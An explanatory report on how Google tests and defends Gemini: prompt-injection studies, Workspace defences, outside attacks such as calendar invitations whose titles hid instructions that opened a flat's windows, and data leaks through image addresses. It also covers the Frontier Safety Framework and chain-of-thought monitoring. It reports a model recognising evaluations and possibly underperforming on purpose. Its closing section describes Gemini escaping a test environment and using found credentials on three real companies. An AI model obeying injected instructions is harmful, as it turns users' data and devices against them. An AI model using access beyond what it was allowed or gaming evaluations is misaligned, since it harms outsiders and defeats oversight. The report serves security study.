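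Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at other kinds of hacking also tend to be better at prompt injection. They compared five models' performance as attackers with their scores on ExploitBench, which tests how well models find and exploit software flaws. Argon had by far the highest score, 87.4%, and was the best attacker. But GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, was no better at attacking Argon than Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%. With only five models, the evidence for the pattern comes largely from Argon.

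Like Shi and colleagues, the researchers disabled the defences that Google places around the Gemini models. The exception was a smaller experiment with scenarios from AgentDojo, an older public benchmark, in which they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service with all its included defences switched on. The attacker, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with 25 attempts at each. An attack that Meta's researchers had published as open-source software succeeded in 2. GLM-5.3's success rate was lower than the rate in the main experiments, but the defences can't be the only reason, because the scenarios were different, the attacker was weaker and it had far fewer attempts.

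Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers need several layers of defence and should not rely on hardening the model alone. They cite CaMeL as one alternative, a design that uses established computer security principles to limit what an injection can do. Fabian, Shi and other researchers from the Gemini paper co-wrote the CaMeL paper. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, also from November 2026, describes such layers in the company's products, including classifiers that scan emails before the model reads them and fixed rules on which web addresses it may open.

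## Testing Gemini in Google Workspace against hidden instructions

DeepMind's researchers mostly attacked Gemini without the safeguards that surround it in Google's products. People who use Gemini in Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, Docs and Calendar, get the model with those safeguards.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how Google turns a successful attack into a defence. Adam Gavish, of Google's GenAI Security Team, wrote in April that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a company solves once. He describes a cycle of finding attacks, recording them, updating the defences and measuring the result.

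### From a finding to a catalogue entry

Google collects attacks from four sources:

- Human red teaming: specialised teams simulate attacks based on realistic user profiles, and work with product teams to fix what they find.
- Automated red teaming: software generates and refines attacks.
- The AI Vulnerability Reward Program: Google pays outsiders who report flaws, and invites some of them to live hacking events where they can attack features before release.
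- Public disclosures: Google watches social media, press releases and blogs for attacks that other people have published, and tries them on its own products.

Gavish doesn't name the AI Red Team. The human testing resembles the team's exercises, but a description of the post's flowchart refers to the same work as penetration testing, which Google's red teamers distinguish from their own work. It's therefore unclear how much of the human testing Fabian's team does. The automated testing sounds like the system that Google DeepMind described in 2025, though Gavish doesn't make that connection.

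Attacks from all four sources go into one catalogue. Google's trust, security and safety staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, record the technique and the kind of harm, and assign it to someone to deal with. Suppose a tester shares a document with hidden instructions for Gemini to add a link to a fake sign-in page whenever it summarises the file. The staff might record the technique as hidden text in a document and the harm as phishing, and assign the attack to the people responsible for Gemini in Docs.

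Blocking only that document would be of little use, since an attacker could change a few words. Google therefore uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of each catalogued attack. In the invented example, these might use other wordings or languages, or put the instruction in an email instead of a document. Gavish says the new workflow has increased the generation of such data by 75%, though more test data does not by itself make Gemini harder to attack.

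### Updating the defences

Google had described the safeguards ten months earlier in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Gavish explains how the company keeps them current, which depends on the kind of defence.

| Kind of defence | Example | How Google updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: fixed rules outside the model | A user asks Gemini to delete Saturday's events, and Gemini lists them and waits for confirmation | Changes the settings of a central policy engine |
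| Machine learning: separate models that detect attacks | A classifier finds malicious instructions in an email and removes it from the material Gemini uses | Retrains the classifier on the new variants |
| Language-model instructions | Text around the outside content reminds Gemini to do the user's task and ignore other commands | Rewrites the instructions and compares the results |
| Model hardening | Gemini itself recognises a command inside a document and summarises the document anyway | Trains Gemini on new attack patterns |

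Fixed rules are the quickest to change. If attackers start using one distinctive phrase or web address, Google can block that pattern without retraining a model. Gavish calls this a "point fix", and an attacker who rewords the instruction may get around it. Rules about actions are harder to evade. Google's policies on tool chaining, for example, govern what Gemini may do with one tool after using another. Such a policy could stop Gemini from opening a web address right after reading an email from a stranger, whatever the email said.

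Some rules concern links and images. An image makes it easier to leak data through a web address, because the browser requests the address without the user clicking anything. Google therefore stops Gemini from displaying images from outside addresses. It also checks links against Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous sites, and replaces bad ones with the words "suspicious link removed".

The classifiers can block an answer, or remove the dangerous email or file and let Gemini answer from the rest. When a defence stops an attack, Gemini may show the user a notice with a link to a help page. The Hacker News identifies the reminders around outside text as spotlighting, a defence that DeepMind's researchers found much weaker once an attacker adapted to it. Workspace uses it alongside other defences, so an attacker who gets past it may still trigger a confirmation request.

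### Measuring each defence

Google then simulates attacks on several Workspace apps, with and without the defence it has changed. If 120 of 1,000 attacks succeeded without a new classifier and 30 succeeded with it, the classifier would have stopped 90 of the 120, or 75%. The result depends on which other defences are on. If the link checks would have stopped 60 of those 90 attacks anyway, the classifier would stop only 30 more. Gavish doesn't say whether the other defences stay on during the test.

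Google keeps some of the synthetic attacks out of the training data and uses them to validate the classifiers, checking that they have not merely memorised their examples. But all the variants are derived from attacks in the catalogue, so the test shows how well a defence recognises variations on known attacks, and much less about how it would handle an attack that nobody has catalogued. The difference can be large. In DeepMind's 2025 experiments, new attacks worked much better than old ones against the hardened model.

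Gavish repeats DeepMind's claim that model hardening works without making Gemini worse at ordinary tasks, but he gives no before-or-after success rates for any defence. Google's 2025 post says Gmail automatically blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure refers to Gmail's ordinary filters, not to attacks on Gemini.

### Invitations that opened windows

The best public evidence of how well Gemini's products resisted outside attackers comes from *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security firm SafeBreach, attacked Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant. They assumed an attacker with ordinary computer skills who knows only the victim's email address.

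In Gemini's assistant, a main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands parts of it to agents for Calendar, Gmail, smart-home devices and so on. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working material is private. These restrictions should stop a malicious calendar entry from reaching the smart-home agent. But the calendar agent has to pass event titles to the orchestrator, and the researchers put their instructions in a title.

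When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, the invitation's title entered the conversation along with those of other events. It contained instructions to wait until the user next typed something ordinary, such as thanks, and then act. On the next turn, Gemini used a different agent to carry them out. The researchers used this method to open a flat's windows and turn on its boiler and lights. With similar invitations, they deleted a calendar event and made Gemini read out abuse. On Android phones, they got Gemini to start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and to open a web page that leaked the titles of six meetings.

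The user's calendar settings determine whether an invitation appears automatically. Google lets people restrict this to known senders, but warns that doing so may reveal to a sender that they aren't in the user's contacts. The researchers think this discourages people from choosing the restriction. It also doesn't help against an attacker the user knows, such as a spouse, boss or former friend.

Nassi and colleagues scored the severity with a method adapted from a car-security standard. Impact is the worst of four kinds of damage: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the user's involvement. For nearly all their attacks, the average was:

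(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The researchers rated four risks critical: opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails, and a worm that would spread from one victim's contacts to the next. They report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but they list ten out of fourteen, which is 71%.

The evidence for the fourteen attacks varies in strength. The researchers inferred that the worm would work because they had managed to steal email subjects, and for the disinformation scenario they relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They ran all their tests on their own accounts and recorded videos, but did not report how often each attack worked, so "very likely" means that an attacker could easily attempt the attack.

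### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings through the reward program on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences and met the researchers online on 6 March. It publicly described its layered defences on 13 June, 111 days after the report, and thanked all three researchers. The classifiers were still rolling out then. In a 26 June statement for the paper, Google said it had deployed the defences before publication.

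Google required confirmation for more actions that involve Workspace data, device control or moving between apps. It improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Its staff then reran the researchers' attacks, along with many variations, and reported that the defences held, but published no results from those tests.

Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with videos of them opening windows. Google may have meant that nobody had used them against real victims. The statement also said that Google had sped up defences "already in progress", so its engineers knew about at least part of the problem before February.

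Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much the risk would fall if Gemini had five defences they recommended, including stricter separation between agents and a comparison of what Gemini would do with and without the outside data. They judged that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. The likelihood falls to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6, or about 1.17, which is "unlikely", and no risk remains above medium. That category ends at 1.2, so one more point on any rating would have moved every attack up a level. The ratings are the researchers' opinion, and they didn't build the defences to test them.

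### Other ways in

Outsiders found several other weaknesses in Gemini products around the same time and later. The security company Tenable (2025) reported on 4 April 2025 that an attacker could place instructions in a user's search history, which Gemini used to personalise its answers. Gemini could then leak the user's location and saved personal details through a link. Google rolled back the vulnerable model, which was a blunter fix than adding a filter but removed the immediate risk.

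In June 2025, the security company Noma found a flaw it named GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI tools for companies, and in Vertex AI Search. Noma reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. In the attack described in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, an outside attacker shared a document or sent an email containing instructions to search the company's files and put the results in the address of an image. When an employee ran a relevant search, Gemini also ran the attacker's search, and the employee's browser sent out the results when it requested the image.

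In a post of 13 June, Google had said Gemini was safe from this trick, which was already known from EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The post covered Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app, so it wasn't wrong, but Gemini Enterprise customers didn't have the same protection. Google fixed the Gemini Enterprise flaw by November, about five months after Noma reported it. It didn't disclose how, though Noma says the fix dealt with the underlying confusion between instructions and content.

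In January 2026, Çıtak (2026), in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*, reported another calendar attack, in which researchers at the security firm Miggo extracted private meeting data with instructions in ordinary language. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes an attack in which the instructions were in an invitation's description. When the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, it summarised their meetings, wrote the summary into a new event that the attacker could see, and gave the victim a harmless reply.

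Miggo's text didn't look like an attack, because users often ask Gemini to summarise meetings and create events. The request was harmful only because it came from somebody other than the user. Miggo concluded that pattern-based defences are inadequate, which is a fair criticism of point fixes. Its attack also relied on creating an event, which seems less risky than deleting one. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, but SecurityWeek gives no dates, so it isn't clear whether Miggo ran its tests before or after all the 2025 defences were in place.

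Five months later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that prompt injection also worked through Android notifications. Nassi and colleagues had warned in 2025 about assistants that process incoming messages automatically, using Apple's notification summaries as their example.

### What Google pays for

Google has paid outsiders for reporting security flaws since 2010. On 26 October 2023, it published separate criteria for AI findings, organised around the attacks in Fabian and Crisp's report. The criteria also incorporated lessons from the AI Red Team's exercises, one of the few documented cases of the team's work shaping another Google program. The preference for attacks with a victim extended beyond prompt injection. A backdoor or poisoned training data qualified only if the model's output was used to change a victim's account or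 data. Model theft qualified only if the attacker recovered a confidential model's exact architecture or weights.

Google received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000 in rewards in the first year, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other reward programs. Many researchers wanted payment for jailbreaks too. Google excluded them because they lack a victim and because a model may have an unlimited supply of them. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, so it would have to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.

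Staff had trouble reproducing even well-documented reports, partly because models' answers vary randomly. If an attack works 1% of the time, a reviewer who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work at least once, and so can't easily tell a rare flaw from a mistaken report. This makes the catalogue's first step, reproducing the attack, slower and less certain for AI than for ordinary software.

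Google announced a separate bug bounty program for AI in October 2025, in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, together with SAIF 2.0. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are outside its scope. The program does cover changes to a victim's account or data and leaks of sensitive information without approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* also lists "rogue actions" among the flaws that qualify. Apparently Google still pays for attacks like those described above when they affect a victim, but not for showing only that a model will follow an injected instruction.

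The top reward is $20,000, for reporting a way to change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps or the main Workspace applications. Reporting a way to steal sensitive data earns up to $15,000. Google can raise the payment for a single report to as much as $30,000.

By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI findings, probably most of it for one event. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that its first live hacking event devoted to AI, in Tokyo in April 2025, produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. That is roughly $5,700 a report, compared with about $360 in the program's first year. The Tokyo rewards and the first year's $50,000 together exceed the $430,000 figure, so Google may have counted some of the Tokyo rewards elsewhere. Google paid over $17 million across all its reward programs in 2025.

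### Why outsiders keep finding weaknesses

One explanation is that Google's internal testing leaves gaps. Greshake and colleagues had described malicious emails in February 2023, and Google included prompt injection in its own list of attacks that July. Yet in early 2025 three researchers with standard equipment could control a flat's windows through a calendar invitation. GeminiJack used a method of leaking data that Google had already blocked in other products. If the catalogue worked as Gavish describes, a known attack on one Gemini product should soon become a test for all of them. Miggo's later calendar attack suggests that Google's variations on the 2025 attacks may have stayed too close to the originals.

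The other explanation is that Google planned for outsiders to find some of these flaws. It pays them and invites them to attack unreleased features. In 2025 it credited collaboration with them for what it called one of the world's most advanced catalogues of AI vulnerabilities. A few specialised teams can't match the variety of people who might take an interest in Gemini. On this view, a report from Nassi or Noma shows the process working if Google fixes the flaw before criminals find it.

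The public record favours outside researchers, because security firms publicise their successes while Google's red teams keep most of theirs confidential. Researchers who find nothing rarely write about it. The number of published attacks therefore can't show how many weaknesses internal testers caught first. To qualify for a reward, researchers must also give Google time to fix a flaw before they publish. Google says it buys "bugs, not silence" and doesn't try to control what they disclose afterwards.

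If the defences were already in progress, as Google's statement to Nassi and colleagues suggests, internal staff probably knew about the danger, and the report mainly made fixing it urgent. Persuading a company to spend money on a known risk is one of the AI Red Team's own goals, but here three outsiders seem to have done it with videos. Google could test this idea with its own catalogue by counting the attacks that internal teams had recorded before an outsider reported them, and measuring how long each had waited for a fix.

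## How DeepMind's safety testing relates to the AI Red Team

The testers who attacked Gemini in Workspace all played someone with bad intentions, but much of Google DeepMind's own testing doesn't involve playing an attacker. Before it releases a model, DeepMind also checks whether Gemini gives harmful answers to honest users, and whether it is skilled enough at biology or hacking to help a criminal attack somebody else. Fabian's AI Red Team has a narrower job, which Fabian and Rosenblatt describe as thinking like the people who attack AI systems.

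### Safety and security

Shi and colleagues define safety and security in their 2025 paper on prompt injection. Safety means that a model's output fits its developer's values and avoids harmful content such as hate speech, misinformation or instructions for self-harm. Safety failures typically involve no outsider. Security means protecting the model from deliberate manipulation by an adversary. In their example of a battery, safety concerns how often it fails dramatically, and security concerns how easily someone can make it fail remotely.

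Safety testing and security testing need different measurements. A safety tester might accept a model that gives a harmful answer in one ordinary conversation out of 100,000. But an attacker who discovers what triggered that answer can send the same input every time, so a security tester needs to know how the model behaves on the worst input anyone can find. Shi and colleagues note that formal guarantees about the worst case exist only for small models in toy settings. Most security defences make an attack harder and more expensive without ruling it out.

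A model can do well on safety tests and badly on prompt injection tests, or the reverse. An injected email that tells an assistant to forward last month's invoices contains nothing offensive, and users often make the same request. Shi and colleagues point out that a perfectly safe model could still obey it, because the instruction looks legitimate. DeepMind therefore could not reuse its automated jailbreak tests and had to build separate attacks for injection. A model that ignores every injection can still recommend a dangerous dose of medicine to someone who asked in good faith.

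Jailbreaks fit both definitions. The user is a deliberate attacker, and Shi and colleagues class a jailbreak as a type of direct prompt injection. But the attacker gets forbidden content, which is a safety failure. Google's reward program excludes jailbreaks partly because they lack a victim, but a jailbreak that helps somebody make a weapon or break into a network can have victims outside the conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments of resistance to jailbreaks for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm.

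An AI agent that acts on its own is harder to classify. Shi and colleagues write that in the worst case "the adversary could be the model itself", if its goals differ from the user's. By that reading, a misaligned agent is a security problem even without an outside attacker, and the company has to watch it much as it would watch an employee who might be a malicious insider. According to Punto Informatico, Google trained Argon to respect the boundaries of the systems it works in, report negative results honestly, and stop to ask a person for confirmation. Google also built a tool that reads an agent's actions and chain of thought as it works and can block a violation. The blogger thezvi writes that the company avoids training the model directly against these monitors. A model trained that way might just learn to make its reasoning look more innocent.

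In 2023 Google staff had a different way of sorting these cases, by who causes the harm. The slides that Brunner and colleagues showed at DEF CON have three levels:

- Level 1, misalignment: the model departs from what its developer or user intended, for example by inventing facts or threatening the user.
- Level 2, "1v1": the user attacks the model, to jailbreak it, extract its training data or steal it.
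- Level 3, "free for all": a third party takes control of the model and uses it against the user, for example to steal data or to steer the user towards an advertiser's products.

Data poisoning is an awkward case in this scheme too. The slides put it at level 1, although poisoning requires an attacker. The placement makes some sense from a tester's point of view. If a model praises a politician for no good reason, the tester can't tell from the answer whether a saboteur planted the bias or the model picked it up from ordinary web pages.

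### Testing Gemini's content

DeepMind's content tests compare Gemini's output with Google's rules on harmful material. Google (2026) lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the main areas. Thezvi notes that one rule bans medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, so Gemini may explain how doctors treat an infection but may not recommend drinking bleach.

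For Argon, Google used automated and human evaluations during and after training, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews. In the model card, a short public summary of how it built and tested the model, Google reports that the red team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That phrase doesn't specify how many failures Google would accept, and Thezvi did not find it reassuring. The card's "red teaming" is probably closer to what Fabian and Crisp call adversarial testing, so the term is not evidence that Fabian's team took part.

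Google has not always published such results on time. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available without a model card, although Google had publicly committed to reporting its models' capabilities and risks. A DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that a report was coming. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Argon's card to 13 October 2026, the day of the general release. The company also published a much longer safety and security report for Argon.

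### Dangerous capabilities

DeepMind looks for rarer and more serious harm under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The first version dates from May 2024, and version 3.1 from 17 April 2026. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for machine-learning research and misalignment.

DeepMind's misuse tests examine whether Gemini could help an attacker, for example a criminal targeting a hospital, whereas the AI Red Team's exercises treat Gemini as the target and might examine whether a criminal could get into it. Both involve a hostile outsider, so the misuse tests don't fit Shi and colleagues' definition of safety very well, even though DeepMind puts them in a safety framework.

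The framework's main thresholds are *Critical Capability Levels* (CCLs), the minimum abilities at which a model without protective measures could lead to severe harm. In April DeepMind added *Tracked Capability Levels* (TCLs), which are lower and concern significant but less severe risks. For each critical level, the framework also recommends how well a developer should protect the model's weights, on a RAND Corporation scale where higher numbers mean stronger protection.

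| Area | What a model would have to be able to do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (CCL) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks (CCL) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Manipulation (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Level 2+ |
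| Faster AI research (CCL) | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
| Automated AI research (CCL) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Understand its circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | Judged case by case |

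DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it first checks whether the model's abilities have grown enough to warrant another full assessment. The assessment relies on "early warning evaluations", which test the model in specific threat scenarios. Because a model may improve before its next assessment, DeepMind also sets an alert threshold that the model is meant to reach before the critical level.

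Suppose that solving 80 of 100 hacking tasks would count as critical and that the alert threshold is 50. If a model solves 55, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and writes a response plan. The plan will usually include extra protections, but if DeepMind judges the model still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. That can be reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than expected, but it also lets the company change a threshold that its own model has just reached. The real thresholds can depend on expert judgement as well as scores.

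The testers also have to get the best performance they can out of the model. DeepMind tries to give it suitable tools and extra computing power, so that the result reflects what a determined person could build with it. As in red teaming, a half-hearted attempt would make the risk look smaller than it is.

In 2026, Gemini moved closer to the critical levels. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of the card Google published in February, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. By October, according to a passage quoted by Thezvi, Google concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without protective measures, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons information and the tracked level for stealth. The Argon report found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although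 some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved.

"Cannot rule out" is a weaker statement than "has reached". Some of the uncertainty exists because nobody can observe how many people a model would help to carry out an attack. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data, and said it used them mainly to decide which scenarios matter most.

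A model might also notice that it is being tested. Thezvi reports that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier models did, and finds it unclear how much this affects the results. In reasoning he quotes, Argon rightly decides against tampering with a compiler, but its reason is that it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Google DeepMind's assessment of weapons risks has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, which means doing worse than the model can in order to seem harmless.

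When a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind applies two groups of protections. *Deployment mitigations* limit what users can do with the released model, for example by training it to refuse, monitoring accounts and checking users' identities. *Security mitigations* stop people from stealing or altering the weights, since a thief could remove every other protection. DeepMind bases the security mitigations in the company's main safety document on SAIF.

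They are also where an attack team fits most clearly into the framework. Level 2+ may include insider-risk teams, background checks, inspection of training data for tampering, and "advanced red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries". The red-teaming closely matches what Fabian's teams do, although DeepMind doesn't name them. If the AI Red Team tried to steal Argon's weights and went undetected, DeepMind would learn that its protection was weaker than the framework recommends. None of its tests of the model's abilities could reveal this.

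### Outside testers and the release decision

DeepMind also gives outsiders access to some models before release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described the arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers, whom Google did not name, examined autonomous behaviour, cybersecurity, weapons and risks to society. The longest test lasted between three and five weeks. Testers queried the model through a programming interface with the safety filters off, and had higher usage limits than ordinary customers.

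Turning off the filters suits a test of dangerous capabilities because it shows what the model itself can do, but it doesn't show whether the filters would stop a criminal. Testers who see only the model's answers can't examine its weights or training, so they depend on the company for much of what they know about the system. Google didn't log or keep the testers' queries or the model's answers. That protects the testers' methods, but it means DeepMind learns only what they choose to report.

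Google DeepMind's report on Argon has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, according to The Indian Express. It gave the model first to cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, who were both early customers and testers of the safeguards. Google planned to use their feedback to adjust the safeguards before opening the model to everyone.

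Google released its next model in the same way. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported on 29 October that Google would give Gemini 4 Carbon, which specialises in software engineering and cybersecurity, to a subset of cyber defenders first. DeepMind's list of model cards still had no entry for Carbon on 23 November. The framework allows DeepMind to skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the company's internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. Google may have assessed Carbon anyway without publishing a card. But the public can't yet compare Carbon with the thresholds, and the comparison is important because, in outside evaluations without guardrails, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities and 54.8% on one of judging whether attackers could exploit them.

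DeepMind doesn't say exactly who makes the final decision. Under the framework, the "appropriate governance function" must judge the remaining risk acceptable before a model that has reached a threshold is released outside the company. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems. The framework doesn't name either of the two likely candidates on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads.

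The criteria give reviewers considerable freedom. They may consider whether a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker protections, because Google's release would then add less risk. This is logical for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and that it balances safety with innovation.

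For a model that has reached a critical level, the reviewers also need a *safety case*, a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's case that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. They found it unusually explicit about its structure and about evidence that could undermine it. They also recommend that reviewers check whether a safety case clearly states which decision it is meant to support. DeepMind's framework states the purpose of the safety case but doesn't identify who makes the decision.

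Neither the framework nor Fabian and Rosenblatt's article gives the AI Red Team a formal part in this decision, such as a right to stop a release, though the team may well influence managers through its attack narratives.

### Who tests what

The August 2023 DEF CON talk "AI red teaming tradecraft: A team of teams approach" is still the best public description of how the two organisations divided the work. Fabian and Brunner gave it with their colleagues Sarah Hodkinson and Mikel Rodriguez. Hodkinson managed a program of red teams across research on models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and specialised in misuse and abuse. Rodriguez led DeepMind's ReBl team and had earlier helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense.

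The speakers matched their methods to three situations. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Situation | Testing they recommended | What a tester might try |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model through a programming interface | An ordinary red team may be enough | Break into the servers or steal a customer's access key |
| Developing a model | An ordinary red team attacks the infrastructure and supply chain, AI red teamers join the research, and others run adversarial tests on the model | Tamper with the training data, or search for prompts that get past the model's training |
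| Building a model into a product | Ordinary red teaming, AI red teaming and adversarial testing together | Use a calendar invitation to make an assistant open somebody's windows |

The advice on interfaces is the most outdated. An ordinary red team would look for a way into the servers, but a competitor who wants to copy a model can buy access and ask it questions, as in the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that Google later reported. Detecting this takes people who can recognize a useful set of training questions.

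Research and product work differ in timing. In research, the speakers advised red teamers to join early, test continuously, agree on how to measure success, and get to know the teams that will fix the problems. For a finished product, they recommended a realistic end-to-end attack based on how people use the product, with a clear way to report and manage the resulting bugs. DeepMind's automated attacks on Gemini follow the research pattern because they run against successive versions of the model, while Fabian's exercises follow the product pattern. The speakers also counted outsiders as part of the system, through vulnerability rewards, feedback on jailbreaks, and rewards for finding bias.

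The AI Red Team draws on DeepMind's research. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the team's attack narratives in turn "fuel our research" and inform product development and security spending, but they give no example of a finding that changed how DeepMind trained Gemini.

Some people also work across the boundary. Fabian co-wrote the CaMeL paper on containing prompt injection with several DeepMind researchers. John "Four" Flynn, one of Shi's co-authors, also helped write the September 2025 post in which Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version of the Frontier Safety Framework. Anca Dragan, who also helped write that post, later presented Argon's safety and security measures together in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post with Raluca Ada Popa (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

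Much less is public about reporting lines. Fabian's title in March 2026 was director of red teaming at Google, but Google hasn't published whom he reports to. It is also unclear whether DeepMind still has a team called ReBl, who leads it, or how the two groups decide which of them tests a new Gemini feature. The arrangement matters because a team outside DeepMind is freer to report flaws that embarrass the people who built the model, but it may learn about a design later than colleagues who helped plan it.

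### The Irregular test of May 2026

Google's outside testing harmed its reputation in 2026 and may have put others at some risk. In May, the Israeli company Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking skills in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of information. Over several runs, Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. There is no sign that the AI Red Team had any part in the test.

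Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini was told to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The practice environment should have had no internet connection, but it did. In one run, Gemini found the real company's service and worked out its password. In two others, it searched for the name online, found login details for other companies in public code repositories, and used them.

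Irregular and Google both attribute the incident to a fault in the test setup. Google told reporters that a bug had given the model internet access, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, and Irregular called it "the same issue" behind incidents that other AI companies had already disclosed. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, citing The Guardian, says somebody had turned the connection on by mistake.

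Irregular told Google in late July, about two months after the event. The public learned of it in mid-September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it. Google said it saw no need to announce it because the companies suffered no damage, though it had made sure they knew. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their own cases voluntarily. DeepMind's framework would not have required an announcement. It says only that the company aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

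Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had "guessed credentials to access websites it thought were part of the test", and that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped." According to Haber.ba's *AI se oteo kontroli*, she added that Google had worked with its partner to change the testing process, and that the events showed it was important to train powerful models to act responsibly. Irregular said it had fixed the faults on its side weeks earlier.

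Adkins's explanation is most convincing for the company with the matching name. It is less obvious why Gemini would have mistaken other companies' login details for part of the exercise. Google did not name the companies and said only that the model wasn't the latest one, so outsiders have had to rely on the two firms' accounts. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini apparently took no data.

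The AI Red Team's rules of engagement would have prohibited all three intrusions, because none of the systems belonged to Alphabet. Irregular's test needed no rule about ownership while the companies were fictional and the network was closed, so when the connection opened, only the model's own judgement protected the outsiders.

The case also falls between Shi and colleagues' definitions. Google told the Journal that it didn't consider this misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it understood what it had done. If so, no adversary was involved, and the event is a safety problem, like a battery failing by itself. But the three companies' passwords had been used without permission, which any of their security teams would treat as an intrusion.

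Google has since reported progress on this behaviour. According to Help Net Security, Carbon took 26% fewer actions beyond the scope of its task, and serious alerts during coding work with Google's teams fell by almost 80%. Google did not give the underlying counts, so it is unclear how many such actions remain, and one was enough to get Gemini into each of the three companies.
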